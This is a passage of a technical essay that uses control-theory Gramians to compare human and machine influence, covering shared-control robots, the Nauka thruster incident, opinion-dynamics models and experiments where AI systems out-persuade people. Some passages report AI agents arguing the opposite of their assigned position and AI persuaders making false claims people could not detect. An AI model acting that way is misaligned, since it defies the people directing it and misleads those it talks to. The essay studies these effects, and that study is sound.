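The designer writes down a desired Gramian P_d, which is long in the directions where the user should have influence and short elsewhere. Not every Gramian is achievable, because the machine can only act through B. The method finds the achievable Gramian closest to P_d in the Bures–Wasserstein distance, and then a feedback K that produces it. When the ellipsoids of two Gramians have their axes in the same directions, the square of this distance is the sum of the squared differences between their half-axes. The group's earlier method used another distance, and its search could get stuck at a solution that wasn't the best. With the new distance, there is at most one best solution, and standard software can find it.

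The main example is a robot that guides a visually impaired person along a path. The person pulls on a handle, and the robot should respond to a pull along the path but hardly at all to a pull off it. The desired Gramian has an entry of 1 for position along the path and 0.001 for position across it. With the other variables left free, moving the robot one unit sideways should then take the user 1,000 units of energy, compared with 1 unit for moving it the same distance forward.

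| Design | Entry for sideways position | User's energy to move one unit sideways | Simulated time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 0.0648 | 15 | 12.6 s |
| New method | 0.0020 | 500 | 13.8 s |
| New method with a cap of 0.001 | 0.0010 | 1,000 | 15.4 s |

Without any pull from the user, the robot took 35.8 seconds. The new method missed its sideways target by a factor of two, probably because such a short half-axis contributes almost nothing to the distance. Adding the cap fixed this and kept the robot closer to the path. The new method took about 0.1 seconds to compute each step, while the earlier one took 0.33 seconds, longer than the 0.2 seconds between the robot's control updates.

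The study used simulations with no human participants, and the simulated user only pulled straight ahead. It therefore doesn't show what happens when a user has a good reason to leave the path, such as avoiding a hole that the robot hasn't detected. With the capped design, such a user would meet a thousand times the resistance because the designer chose that value.

The robot example also shows a serious weakness of the split Gramian. The model assumes that the user's pull and the robot's motors act through the same matrix B. If their inputs are in the same units and neither reacts to the other, W_H and W_A are identical over any fixed horizon, and each group supplies half the effort in every direction. An analyst who looked only at the input channels would therefore report equal capacity, even though whether the user can easily steer sideways depends on the robot's feedback.

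Nishimoto and colleagues also prove that their method becomes H2 control, a standard technique for suppressing disturbances, as the desired Gramian shrinks to zero. H2 control minimises the total variance that random noise causes in the state, which equals the trace of the Gramian from the noise to the state. If people's inputs enter the system in the same places as the noise, a controller that suppresses the noise as well as possible also makes the trace of W_H as small as possible, even if nobody intends it to. Outside robotics too, an automated process that treats every departure from its target as an error will tend to resist deliberate human changes along with accidental ones.

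The feedback can also change. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) simulates a car in which a driver and an automatic system turn the same steering wheel. Each has a target angle and pulls the wheel towards it as if through a spring and a damper. When the wheel is still and the road exerts no force on it, its angle is roughly the average of the two targets, weighted by the stiffness of their springs. If the automation's spring is nine times as stiff as the driver's and its target is straight ahead, a driver who aims for 10 degrees gets about 1 degree.

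Their controller adjusts its own stiffness and damping while operating. In simulated attempts to avoid an obstacle, it became stiffer when the driver's steering was insufficient and softer when authority was supposed to pass to the driver. Drivers can also shift the balance of authority, for instance by tightening their grip. In such a system, W_H is valid only for the current settings, which the machine can change within a single manoeuvre.

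### The participation matrix

A chemical plant may have dozens of valves and dozens of temperatures to control, so process engineers have long apportioned influence among inputs to decide which valve should control which temperature. Conley and Salgado introduced the participation matrix for this purpose in 2000.

The matrix combines the controllability Gramian with a second one, the observability Gramian Q. If a system starts in state x and receives no input, x^T Q_i x is the sum of the squared values of output i as the system settles. The entry for output i and input j is

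tr(W_j Q_i) / tr(W Q),

where W_j is the Gramian for input j alone, and W and Q are the sums over all inputs and outputs. An input gets a large entry if it easily moves states that strongly affect that output. All the entries add up to 1, so they look like shares of influence.

For the two-node chain, with both nodes as outputs, the matrix is as follows.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 40% | 0% |
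| Node 2 | 20% | 40% |

People's total share is 60%. On node 2, their share is half the machine's, although they supplied only a quarter as much as the machine in the joint effort. This is because, in discrete time, the participation matrix counts each squared response once for every step it takes to arrive. People's effect on node 2 takes two steps, so it counts twice. This rule favors slow channels, which is odd for a measure of influence because a slow response is usually a disadvantage when there is a deadline.

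Bengtsson, Wik and Svensson (2019), in *Resolving issues of scaling for gramian based input-output pairing methods*, applied the matrix to a simulated network of heat exchangers. Four bypass valves, U1 to U4, adjust how much hot fluid skips each exchanger to control four temperatures, T1 to T4.

| | U1 | U2 | U3 | U4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 15% | 0.05% | 5.6% | 13% |
| T2 | 0% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 55% |
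| T3 | 5.8% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| T4 | 0% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Total | 21% | 1% | 8.5% | 70% |

The usual procedure assigns one valve to each temperature so that the chosen entries have the largest possible sum. Here it assigned U2 to T3, although U2 affects T4 about eleven times as strongly, because the entries for U2 are so small that a bad choice for it barely lowers the sum. With the best tuning, the resulting controllers had a mean squared error of 3,235, compared with 1,788 and 990 for the assignments from two methods that don't use Gramians. Both methods assigned U2 to T4.

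A valve with 1% of the influence still mattered because each temperature needed its own valve and the stronger valves were more useful elsewhere. A small human share of the influence over an automated system could be important for the same reason, if people's inputs are the best available way to correct a particular outcome.

Engineers normally try to prevent such problems by scaling every input and output to the same range. Bengtsson and colleagues had already done this for the valves, and they tested the temperatures with changes of equal size. They proposed also dividing each row of the matrix by its total, then each column by its total, and repeating until every total equals 1. The result doesn't depend on the original units. This scaling also produced better assignments for the heat exchangers and in most tests on random systems with five inputs and five outputs. In one test with widely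 varying strengths of influence, it raised the participation matrix's average score from 0.30 to 0.67, where 1 would mean always matching the best assignment found by any method.

We can't use this solution to tell whether people or machines have more influence, because it gives every input the same total by construction. It still shows which outcomes each input is best suited to control.

### Adoption figures and steering capacity

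Organisations can easily count the tasks they give to AI, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a blog post about tracking gradual disempowerment, argues that these counts usually don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, the post argues, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would welcome the help.

The one-variable system makes the objection precise. An adoption figure would record a machine acting continuously under all three of the rules −4x, +0.5x and −4(x − r). The first rule multiplies the energy the person needs to reach 1 by five, the second halves it, and the third reduces it by more than two thirds for anyone with access to the dial. Adding up the machine's effort wouldn't solve the problem, because the same amount of effort can help or hinder a person.

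The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. It also supports trying formal measures of empowerment, but cautions that they may not be suitable goals for an AI agent. For example, an AI could give someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, and that person wouldn't be particularly empowered. A measure based on the Gramian would still give that person an excellent score, because x^T W^-1 x is the energy needed by a controller who knows A and B and can work out the best input.

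One commenter on the post compares a piano with software that edits sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but a piano helps most people who want to compose much more. Control energy captures part of this difference, since a system can pass Kalman's test and still take enormous effort to steer. The rest of the difference is that a pianist can predict what each key will do, which control energy doesn't measure. The post therefore proposes counting people as less empowered when they are less able to predict how a system will behave.

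It also proposes testing whether people approve whatever a machine recommends by sending them cases they ought to reject. W_H can't detect this habit because the Gramian describes what people's inputs could achieve if they used them, so an official who signs everything has the same W_H as one who reads every file. A second commenter replies that such tests tend to look for failures the evaluator already expects, and that they can overlook incentives within an institution, such as a fear of liability that stops people from acting on a problem they have correctly identified.

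The effect of feedback suggests that, for the parts a Gramian can measure, comparing people's capacity with and without the automation is more useful than comparing people with machines. The comparison uses the eigenvalues of W_off^-1 W_on, where W_off is the human Gramian with the automation off and W_on is the human Gramian with it running. In the one-variable system, the eigenvalue is 0.2 for the rule −4x and 2 for +0.5x. In the chain where the machine cancels everything that arrives at node 2, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so people keep all their capacity in one direction and lose all of it in the other. Both matrices describe the same people using the same inputs, so the comparison doesn't require converting between human and automated effort. If the automation gives people a dial, the dial's contribution belongs in W_on.

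The robot, the steering wheel and the heat exchangers are engineering simulations with known equations, and none of them is evidence that the method would work in an institution. A bank or a benefits office would have to estimate W_off from a period before the automation arrived, or from a branch that doesn't use it, and either could differ in other ways too. Staff who have relied on a system for years may also have lost skills they had before it, and switching it off today would then give a different W_off from the original. The measured change includes this loss of skill only if the earlier baseline is used.

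## A space station module that fired its thrusters without command

On 29 July 2021, about three hours after the Russian module Nauka docked with the International Space Station, a software fault started its thrusters, which pushed the station out of its normal orientation. NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) says the crew was never in danger. Flight director Zebulon Scoville said in an interview reprinted by the NZ Herald that controllers couldn't switch the thrusters off. Nauka took direct commands only from a ground station in Russia, and the next pass over Russia was 70 minutes away. So the controllers fired thrusters on another module, and then on a docked cargo ship, to push the other way. Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes, reportedly because they had run out of propellant. The station turned about 540 degrees before coming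 to rest.

Engineers call this a loss of control authority. A dead thruster drops out of the matrix B, but a runaway one keeps pushing, and the others have to overcome it. The theory splits the inputs into controlled ones, u_c, and uncontrolled ones, u_uc. In 2020, Bouvier and Ornik worked out the conditions under which a linear system can still reach a target whatever the uncontrolled inputs do. With colleagues, they then measured how much longer reaching the target takes after such a failure. In *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, Padmanabhan and Ornik (2024) ask how much more energy it takes.

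### Which engine can the robot afford to lose?

Their example is an underwater robot with three engines. Its position (x, y) changes only when an engine pushes it:

dx/dt = 2u_1 + u_2 + u_3,

dy/dt = 0.2u_1 − u_2 + u_3.

Each input must stay between −1 and 1. Any two of the robot's three engines pass Kalman's test, but to cope with losing the third, the robot also needs those two to be strong enough to cancel the lost engine when it fires at full power.

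| Lost engine | Inputs needed to cancel it | Can the robot still be sure of returning? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 from engine 2, 1.10 from engine 3 | No |
| 2 | 1.11 from engine 1, 1.22 from engine 3 | No |
| 3 | 0.91 from engine 1, 0.82 from engine 2 | Yes, but slowly |

In the worst case, only a loss of control over engine 3 is survivable, and it leaves engine 1 with just 9% of its strength for steering. The Gramian of the two remaining engines doesn't show this, because it describes what they could do if the uncontrolled engine were switched off.

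### Energetic resilience

Padmanabhan and Ornik define their measure for the task of returning to the origin by a deadline T:

1. Find the minimum energy with every actuator working.
2. For a given behaviour of the lost actuators, find the minimum energy the remaining ones need.
3. Add the energy of the lost actuators themselves, which may draw on the same fuel, and take the total for the worst behaviour.
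4. Divide the first energy by this worst-case total. The energetic resilience is the lowest value of this ratio over all starting points at least a distance R away.

A value of 1/2 means that the failure at most doubles the energy needed. The minimum distance R is needed because the energy needed without the failure approaches zero near the origin, while the energy needed to resist a runaway actuator does not.

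In a system without internal dynamics, a push has the same effect whenever it occurs, so the cheapest input is constant. With all actuators working, the Gramian is T B B^T, and returning from x_0 takes x_0^T W^-1 x_0, as usual. If one actuator fails, the worst it can do is push at full power in one direction throughout. The total energy is then

‖B_c†(x_0 + sT B_uc)‖²/T + T,

where B_c and B_uc are the columns of B for the working and lost actuators, † is the pseudoinverse, and s is 1 or −1, whichever gives the larger total. The T at the end is the lost actuator's own energy. (When Padmanabhan and Ornik expand this expression, one term contains the size of B_uc where the algebra gives the size of B_c†B_uc. For the robot this overstates the energy somewhat, but for a system with weak remaining actuators it would understate it.)

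They let engine 3 fail and set both the deadline and the starting distance to 10. The worst case took about 20 times the normal energy, within their general bound of 33 times.

From a start at x = 10, y = 0, the healthy robot needs 1.7 units of energy to return. If engine 3 pushes the wrong way at full power, the other two engines need 23.9 units and engine 3 uses 10, for a total of 33.9, which is where the factor of 20 comes from. However, the robot can't perform this manoeuvre, because engine 1 would have to run at 1.36, which is above its limit. Within 10 units of time, the remaining engines can guarantee a return only from certain starting points, all less than about 4 units away.

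With 50 units of time, the return becomes possible. The damaged robot then uses 132 units of energy, and the healthy one would use only 0.34, so the factor rises to about 390. A later deadline lowers the healthy robot's energy, but the damaged robot must use energy to counteract its own engine for as long as the engine fires. More time can therefore raise the minimum energy here, which it never did in the earlier sections for moving a system away from rest.

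### An extension to nonlinear systems

*Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2025) extends the measure to systems whose response to an input depends on their state. It replaces the ratio of the two energies with their difference, and considers starting points within a distance R of the target.

The minimum energy generally cannot be computed exactly for such systems, so the researchers make two approximations. They take the system's behaviour at the starting point and add an allowance for how much the nonlinear terms could change that behaviour elsewhere. They also replace the energy of the best input with the energy of a constant input that has the same average.

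The example has two variables and two inputs, one of which fails. With a deadline of 1 and a distance of 5, the bound on the extra energy is about 2,640 units, compared with about 2,540 for the approximate worst case. The bound was 3% to 4% too high at every distance tested. Various signals from the failed input, including constant pushes and oscillations, raised the energy by 2,240 to 2,420 units.

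This is less impressive than it sounds, because no permitted inputs could use the thousands of units of energy in the example. Each input is limited to a size of 1, so the two together can use at most 2 units of energy in one unit of time. Most of the energy in the example probably comes from the allowance for nonlinear terms, which grows exponentially with the time allowed. Here the allowance is at least 76 units of distance, though the target is at most 5 units away. The bound is close to an approximation built from the same allowance, but the example gives no evidence that either is close to the energy a real controller would use.

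### What if nobody can see the lost input?

Both papers assume that the lost inputs have a known maximum size and that the controller can measure them. A known maximum seems a fair assumption for a thruster. The theory limits how hard an actuator can push at each moment but not how long it can push, so it does not account for the limited supply of propellant in Nauka's thrusters.

The formulas for a general lost input also use the input's average over the whole period, which a controller can't know until the period ends without predicting it. Suppose the robot starts one unit away along x, and engine 3 alternates between full power forwards and backwards so that its pushes cancel by the deadline. A controller that foresees this needs 0.02 units of energy from the other two engines, while one that cancels each push as it happens needs 15. Foresight makes no difference in the worst case, where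 engine 3 pushes steadily.

If the controller can't observe the lost input, energy is no longer the right measure. Suppose the controller computes a return in 10 units of time, with a plan based on engine 3 being off, while the engine is running at full power. The robot misses its target by 10 units in each direction, a distance of about 14 units. Using more energy doesn't help, because the controller has no information about which way to correct.

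Measuring the robot's position would fix this. The robot moves only when pushed, so any movement that engines 1 and 2 don't explain must come from engine 3. At Mission Control, Scoville could see the thruster firings on video. People who share a system with automated inputs may not be able to observe either the system's movement or those inputs, or may get the information too late to respond.

### Measuring influence in bits

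An alternative approach treats unobserved inputs as random noise and measures how much influence remains despite them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced such a measure, called empowerment, in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a system's final state can carry about the inputs someone chose. One bit corresponds roughly to a choice between two outcomes that an observer could tell apart, and two bits to a choice among four.

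Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, also call this control capacity, and show how to calculate it for a linear system from two Gramians, one for the chosen inputs and one for the noise. Let people choose their inputs, with Gramian W_H, and let the automated inputs be noise, with Gramian W_A. For a single variable, the formula takes three steps:

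1. An input with energy e can move the variable by up to √(e W_H). If people vary their inputs, with an average energy of P, they can therefore give the final state a variance of P W_H.
2. Noise with a variance of N per unit of time adds a variance of N W_A, because the Gramian gives the covariance that random inputs produce.
3. Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel as half the logarithm of one plus the ratio of the two variances.

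The result is

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + P W_H/(N W_A)) bits.

P is people's energy budget for the whole period. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, call it power by convention but note that it has units of energy. N is the strength of the noise where it enters.

In the one-variable system dx/dt = −x + u_H + u_A with unlimited time, W_H and W_A are both 1/2. If people's energy budget P is 1.5 and N is 0.1, people's inputs give x a variance of 0.75 and the noise gives it 0.05. The ratio is 15, and half the base-2 logarithm of 1 + 15 is 2 bits. Doubling people's energy budget adds only about half a bit, and reaching 3 bits takes 4.2 times the original budget.

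With several variables, people have a separate channel for each eigenvalue λ of W_A^-1 W_H, which the previous section used to compare operator and machine direction by direction. A channel that receives a share p of the budget carries ½ log₂(1 + pλ/N) bits. The best way to divide the budget is to use the channels with the largest λ first and add the others only as the budget grows.

Total capacity can hide a serious weakness. The heater operator's λ was 100 for the temperature and 0.01 for the water level. If the machine's inputs are noise with N equal to 1, and the operator has a budget of 3 units, the whole budget goes to the temperature and the capacity is 4.1 bits. The level gets nothing until the budget reaches about 100 units. An operator with the balanced design would influence both variables but have a capacity of only 1.3 bits. With a small budget, the total depends almost entirely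 on the direction that is easiest to steer. Differences in capacity approach differences in the log determinant only when the budget is very large.

### The same system in energy and in bits

Energy and bits respond to different changes in the one-variable system.

| Change to the system | Energy to reach 1 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 bits |
| Noise with 15 times the variance | 2 | 0.5 bits |
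| Automatic feedback of −4x | 10 | 2 bits |
| Recording x in hundredths | 0.0002 | 2 bits |

The stronger noise doesn't change the energy needed to reach 1 on average, but x will typically miss by about 0.9, which control energy doesn't measure. The automatic feedback raises the energy but not the capacity, because it suppresses the noise as much as the person's input. Someone who looked only at the capacity in bits would not notice that a machine had made every lasting change take far more energy. Changing the units affects the energy for a target of 1 but not the capacity.

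The feedback does reduce the capacity if people also read x imperfectly. With a reading error of variance 0.05, the capacity is 1.5 bits without the feedback and 0.9 bits with it, because the feedback shrinks people's effect on x but not the error in reading it.

The deadline also matters less for capacity in bits than for the energy needed to reach 1, which rises steeply as the deadline shortens. In this system, changing the deadline scales both Gramians by the same factor, so with perfect measurements of x, the capacity for a given energy budget is the same at every deadline. More generally, Tiomkin and colleagues found that capacity levels off as the deadline lengthens, because the effects of early inputs fade in a system that settles.

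Control energy is defined for a particular target, whereas capacity counts distinguishable outcomes, whether or not anyone wants them. Researchers have used capacity to give artificial agents a goal without specifying a task. Tiomkin and colleagues linearise a system around its current path, calculate the capacity for small inputs, and let the agent choose the action that raises it most. In their simulations, an agent balanced an inverted pendulum without being rewarded for it. Small pushes grow near the upright position, so the agent can reach more distinct futures there than when the pendulum hangs down. That gives the agent a good reason to stay upright, but a person might value a system precisely because small pushes don't move it to a new state.

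The noise model assumes that the unobserved inputs are random and unrelated to people's choices, but a stuck thruster pushes steadily. At full power for 10 units of time, engine 3 moves the robot 10 units in each direction, while random pushes with a variance of 1 per unit of time would typically move it only about 3. The steady push is therefore much more disruptive than the noise calculation implies, at least until people notice the pattern and correct for it.

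An automated system may also respond to what people do. If it follows a rule people know, that rule belongs in W_H, as with automatic feedback, and only the unpredictable remainder belongs in N. If people don't know the rule and the system tends to oppose them, treating its input as independent noise overstates their influence. Estimating N from a period when people weren't trying to change anything would miss that opposition.

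## Moving opinions in a social network

Campaigners, advertisers and automated accounts often try to steer the same public in different directions. Calculating the energy this takes requires a model of how opinions change, and the simplest is DeGroot's, published in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and at every step each person adopts a weighted average of their own and other people's opinions. The weights form the matrix A, whose rows each add up to 1. A persuader is an input that directly raises or lowers someone's opinion.

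People in DeGroot's model keep no memory of their initial opinions. In 1990 Friedkin and Johnsen introduced a variant in which people are partly stubborn. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) describes them as retaining part of their initial opinion.

### Two people who average

Suppose two people each adopt the average of both opinions at every step, and a persuader can influence only person 1. Whatever the persuader adds in the last step stays with person 1. Anything added earlier ends up split equally between the two people.

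To raise both opinions by one unit in T steps, the persuader adds a total of 2 in equal parts over the first T − 1 steps. The energy is 4/(T − 1), which falls towards zero as T grows. To raise person 1 by one unit and lower person 2 by one, the persuader first lowers both by one, which also takes 4/(T − 1), and then raises person 1 by two in the last step, which takes another 4. The total is 4 + 4/(T − 1), so it never falls below 4.

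| Steps allowed | Energy to raise both by one | Energy to raise one and lower the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 41 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The shared shift lasts without further input, but the disagreement disappears one step later, when both people adopt the average. The persuader can't hold any disagreement steady with access to person 1 alone, because person 2 always moves towards person 1. Holding them at 1 and −1 requires an input to each person and uses a total of 2 units of energy per step.

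Shifting both opinions together takes more energy when people are stubborn. If both people give 10% of the weight to their original opinion and 90% to the average, raising both opinions by one takes at least 0.94 units of energy, however long the persuader has, and moving them apart takes at least 4.94. With 50% of the weight on the original opinion, the minimums rise to 12 and 16. The shared shift also fades once the input stops.

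*How zealots affect the energy cost for controlling complex social networks* (2021) calculates the Gramian for networks that contain zealots, people who never change their opinions. A zealot shifts other people's opinions without any input from the controller, so the energy needed to bring everyone else to a chosen consensus depends on the zealot's opinion and is lowest at one particular value of it.

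### Cheap agreement and costly disagreement

The same pattern holds in larger networks. Roy and Xue (2019), in *Controllability-Gramian Submatrices for a Network Consensus Model*, study averaging networks in which everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and which settle on a consensus if left alone. They prove that the Gramian has the form

W = T (sum of w_i² over the driven people) J + H,

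where J is a matrix of ones and the entries of H stay bounded however large T becomes. The number w_i is person i's influence, meaning how far everyone's opinion eventually moves after a single push of one unit to person i. In the two-person example, w_1 is 1/2.

Moving everyone by one unit over a long horizon T therefore takes energy of roughly 1/(T × the sum of w_i²), which falls towards zero as T grows. A disagreement can be measured by weighting people's opinions with any list of weights d that adds up to zero, such as 1 for one person and −1 for another. Making that weighted difference equal to 1 takes energy 1/(d^T W d). The matrix of ones contributes nothing to d^T W d, so only the bounded part H remains and the energy can't fall to zero. For the two people, d^T W d is 1, so opening a gap of one unit takes 1 unit of energy at every horizon.

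Roy and Xue also show that moving two people in the same direction never takes more energy than moving them by the same amounts in opposite directions, though there can be exceptions with three or more people. If every path from the persuader to a group runs through gatekeepers, moving any member of the group takes at least as much energy as moving the gatekeeper who is easiest to move.

A small bias that acts at every step works like a low-energy shared input. With 101 steps, an input of 0.02 per step to person 1 raises both people by one unit. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect among AI agents. In groups that averaged freely, small distortions in how agents read one another's messages compounded into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents anchored to their initial opinions stayed much closer to the correct value.

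### Where a persuader should start

Zheng, Massai and colleagues (2025), in *U-centrality*, studied a continuous version of the averaging model in which every link is equally strong in both directions. They calculated the minimum energy a persuader needs to raise the sum of everyone's opinions by c within a time T by influencing a single person. To their surprise, it was c²/T in every network, whichever person the persuader chose.

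A link pulls two opinions together at equal rates, so one rises as much as the other falls and the sum stays the same. Only the input changes the sum, and the input that uses the least energy is a constant c/T.

The starting point does affect how evenly the change spreads. Zheng and colleagues therefore rank people by how close the final opinions come to a consensus when the persuader uses the minimum-energy input. Over very short times, the ranking matches the number of contacts each person has, because the change has only begun to reach the nearest people. Over long times, a person's position in the whole network matters more.

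For example, suppose six people stand in a line, each linked to the next, and a seventh is linked only to the second. The second person has three contacts, more than anyone else, and is the best starting point when time is short. With a long deadline, starting with the second person leaves the group about 1.44c/T from consensus, while starting with the third, who has only two contacts but stands nearer the middle, leaves it about 0.67c/T away. Zheng and colleagues found the same contrast in a tree of 50 nodes, the road network of Minnesota and a network of Facebook users.

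If a group drives m people separately, the energy needed to raise the sum of opinions by c in time T falls to c²/(mT). If people control 10 inputs in such a network and machines control 1,000, the machines need a hundredth of the energy that the people need to move the average opinion by the same amount, wherever the inputs are. In networks with one-way links, the energy also depends on the influence weights w_i. These comparisons assume that one unit of human input moves an opinion as far as one unit of automated input.

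### Automated accounts on Twitter

The number of posts is one possible measure of an input's strength. Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018) used it in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* to estimate how far bots (automated accounts) shift opinion on Twitter. They scored each user's opinion from 0 to 1 by applying a neural network to the user's tweets, and treated users within 0.1 of either extreme as stubborn. In their model, every other user's opinion settles at a weighted average of the opinions of the accounts they follow, with more weight on accounts that post more often. They measured the bots' effect as the difference between the average opinion with and without them.

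| Discussion | Bots as a share of users | Modelled effect of the bots |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential debate, 2016 | 0.5% | Average falls from 0.58 to 0.43, away from Trump |
| Brexit, 2018–19 | 5.6% | Almost none |
| Yellow vest protests in France, 2019 | 12% | Large shift towards the protesters |

The number of bots was a poor predictor of their effect. In the US discussion, strongly pro-Trump bots outnumbered strongly anti-Trump bots by 260 to 136, yet the average opinion moved against Trump because the anti-Trump bots posted more.

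That result depends heavily on how the model measures strength. When Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues gave every account the same posting rate, the bots moved the average slightly towards Trump, from 0.23 to 0.25. That change in posting rates alone lowered the average without bots from 0.58 to 0.23, so the choice of weights mattered more than the bots. No one tested the model by removing the bots from Twitter, and post counts don't measure how much reading a post changes a person's opinion.

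### Measured persuasion by people and AI systems

Experiments can measure that change directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. All the human persuaders could win bonuses, and the debaters among them also helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

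| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the 6.6 pence increase from a conversation with a canvasser.

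Suppose, for illustration, that one contact with a machine moves an opinion three times as far as one contact with a person. Because the Gramian squares an input's strength, W_A is then nine times as large as W_H if both act at the same point, and the machine needs a ninth of the energy the person needs to reach any target. To cancel the machine's push, the person needs three times as many contacts and nine times as much energy. The money or attention that contacts require may not grow with the square of their number.

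This evidence is too uncertain to justify using a factor of nine in a real calculation. The 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be well below or above three. On policy attitudes, the AI systems were only about 1.9 times as effective as canvassers, which would multiply the Gramian by about 3.4. The canvassers also had to work with strangers by text, and they might do better face to face.

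The ratio also depends on what counts as one unit of input. If the unit is a conversation, the AI systems were about 1.4 times as effective as the coached debaters, so the Gramian for AI input is about twice as large. But the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead disappeared, so the two Gramians are equal if the unit is a message of about 50 words written at human speed.

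The volume of information seems to explain most of the difference. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

An input can even have the opposite sign from the one intended. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), AI agents ran campaigns for and against various claims. The agent assigned to argue that childhood MMR vaccination causes autism argued the opposite in 97% of its messages.

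### Do people really average?

Simple averaging predicts that any connected group will eventually agree, but many societies don't. Stubbornness can explain lasting disagreement, as can people's tendency to give more weight to like-minded others. In the second case, the weights change with the opinions, so the model is no longer linear and a single Gramian can't describe it.

The Twitter study provides some support for the model of averaging with stubborn people. It predicted other users' opinions from only the network, the posting rates and the stubborn users' opinions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the opinions in users' tweets for the US debate and 0.78 for the other two discussions. But people also choose to follow accounts they already agree with, which would produce a similar correlation even if nobody persuaded anyone. Data on how opinions change over time are a better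 test. On such data, *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites a study in which a model that adds outside events and inertia predicted real social media opinions better than Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

Much of the recent testing uses AI agents that talk to one another. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), the agents' opinions mostly followed Friedkin and Johnsen's model, although the fit was poor for one of the language models. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) finds biases in such agents that Friedkin and Johnsen's model doesn't capture, because they don't depend on the agents' initial opinions.

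Nasim and Fay gave 30 AI agents the same set of starting opinions for every topic, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let them read and rewrite one another's views. Without any campaign, average support fell by 0.15 for the claim about vaccines and autism and rose by 0.15 for the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. These results depart from an averaging model, which uses only the numerical opinions and so predicts the same course for both topics.

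The other departure from linearity appears when two campaigns compete. In a linear model their effects add up, so the best time for one side to send its messages doesn't depend on when the other side sends its own. Nasim and Fay gave two campaigns 250 messages each to argue about whether economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions. The side arguing that it can gained 0.15 by sending early against a late opponent, but only 0.06 when both sent early and 0.03 when both sent late. On average, it gained 0.08 more when the two sides' schedules differed than when they matched (95% interval 0.01 to 0.14). That difference would be zero if the effects added up. Some of it may come from the campaign agents, which could see how many agents the other side had just reached and adapt their messages.

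None of this transfers directly to people. Nasim and Fay present their results as findings about artificial populations, and they cite a benchmark, based on human discussions, in which groups of AI agents converged too much.

The persuasion experiments on people don't fit a model with an input of fixed strength very well. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed little with the position and 3.7 points among those who already agreed more. Averaging towards the persuader's view would produce this pattern, since people further away have further to move, but so would a scale that ends at 100, since people who already agree have less room to move up.

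Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These declines look like the pull of an original opinion in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, but plain averaging with friends who hadn't taken part could also produce them. If links are equally strong in both directions, plain averaging implies that the friends together gain whatever shift in attitude the participant loses, so surveying the friends would help to tell the two models apart.

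## Votes, money and attention as inputs

Yan and colleagues give the effort of changing a few people's opinions as an example of control cost, then measure that cost with the standard formula, which squares the input. Squaring needs some justification when the input is a vote, a donation or an hour of someone's time, and one voting system provides it.

### Why votes might cost their square

In quadratic voting, v votes on a question cost v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Someone who votes on several questions pays the sum of the squares, which is the control energy of those votes.

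Quadratic voting is meant to register how strongly people care. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, object that one person, one vote lets a majority with little at stake overrule a minority with much at stake. Asking people how much they care would invite exaggeration, so quadratic voting makes them pay for each extra vote.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, study a choice between two options in which people buy votes with money. The basic argument for the square is short:

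1. Suppose someone would gain u if their side won. An extra vote is worth u times p to them, where p is the amount by which it raises their side's chance of winning.
2. If v votes cost v², an extra vote costs about 2v. They stop buying when 2v equals pu.
3. If p is the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to u, and the side with the larger total gain wins.

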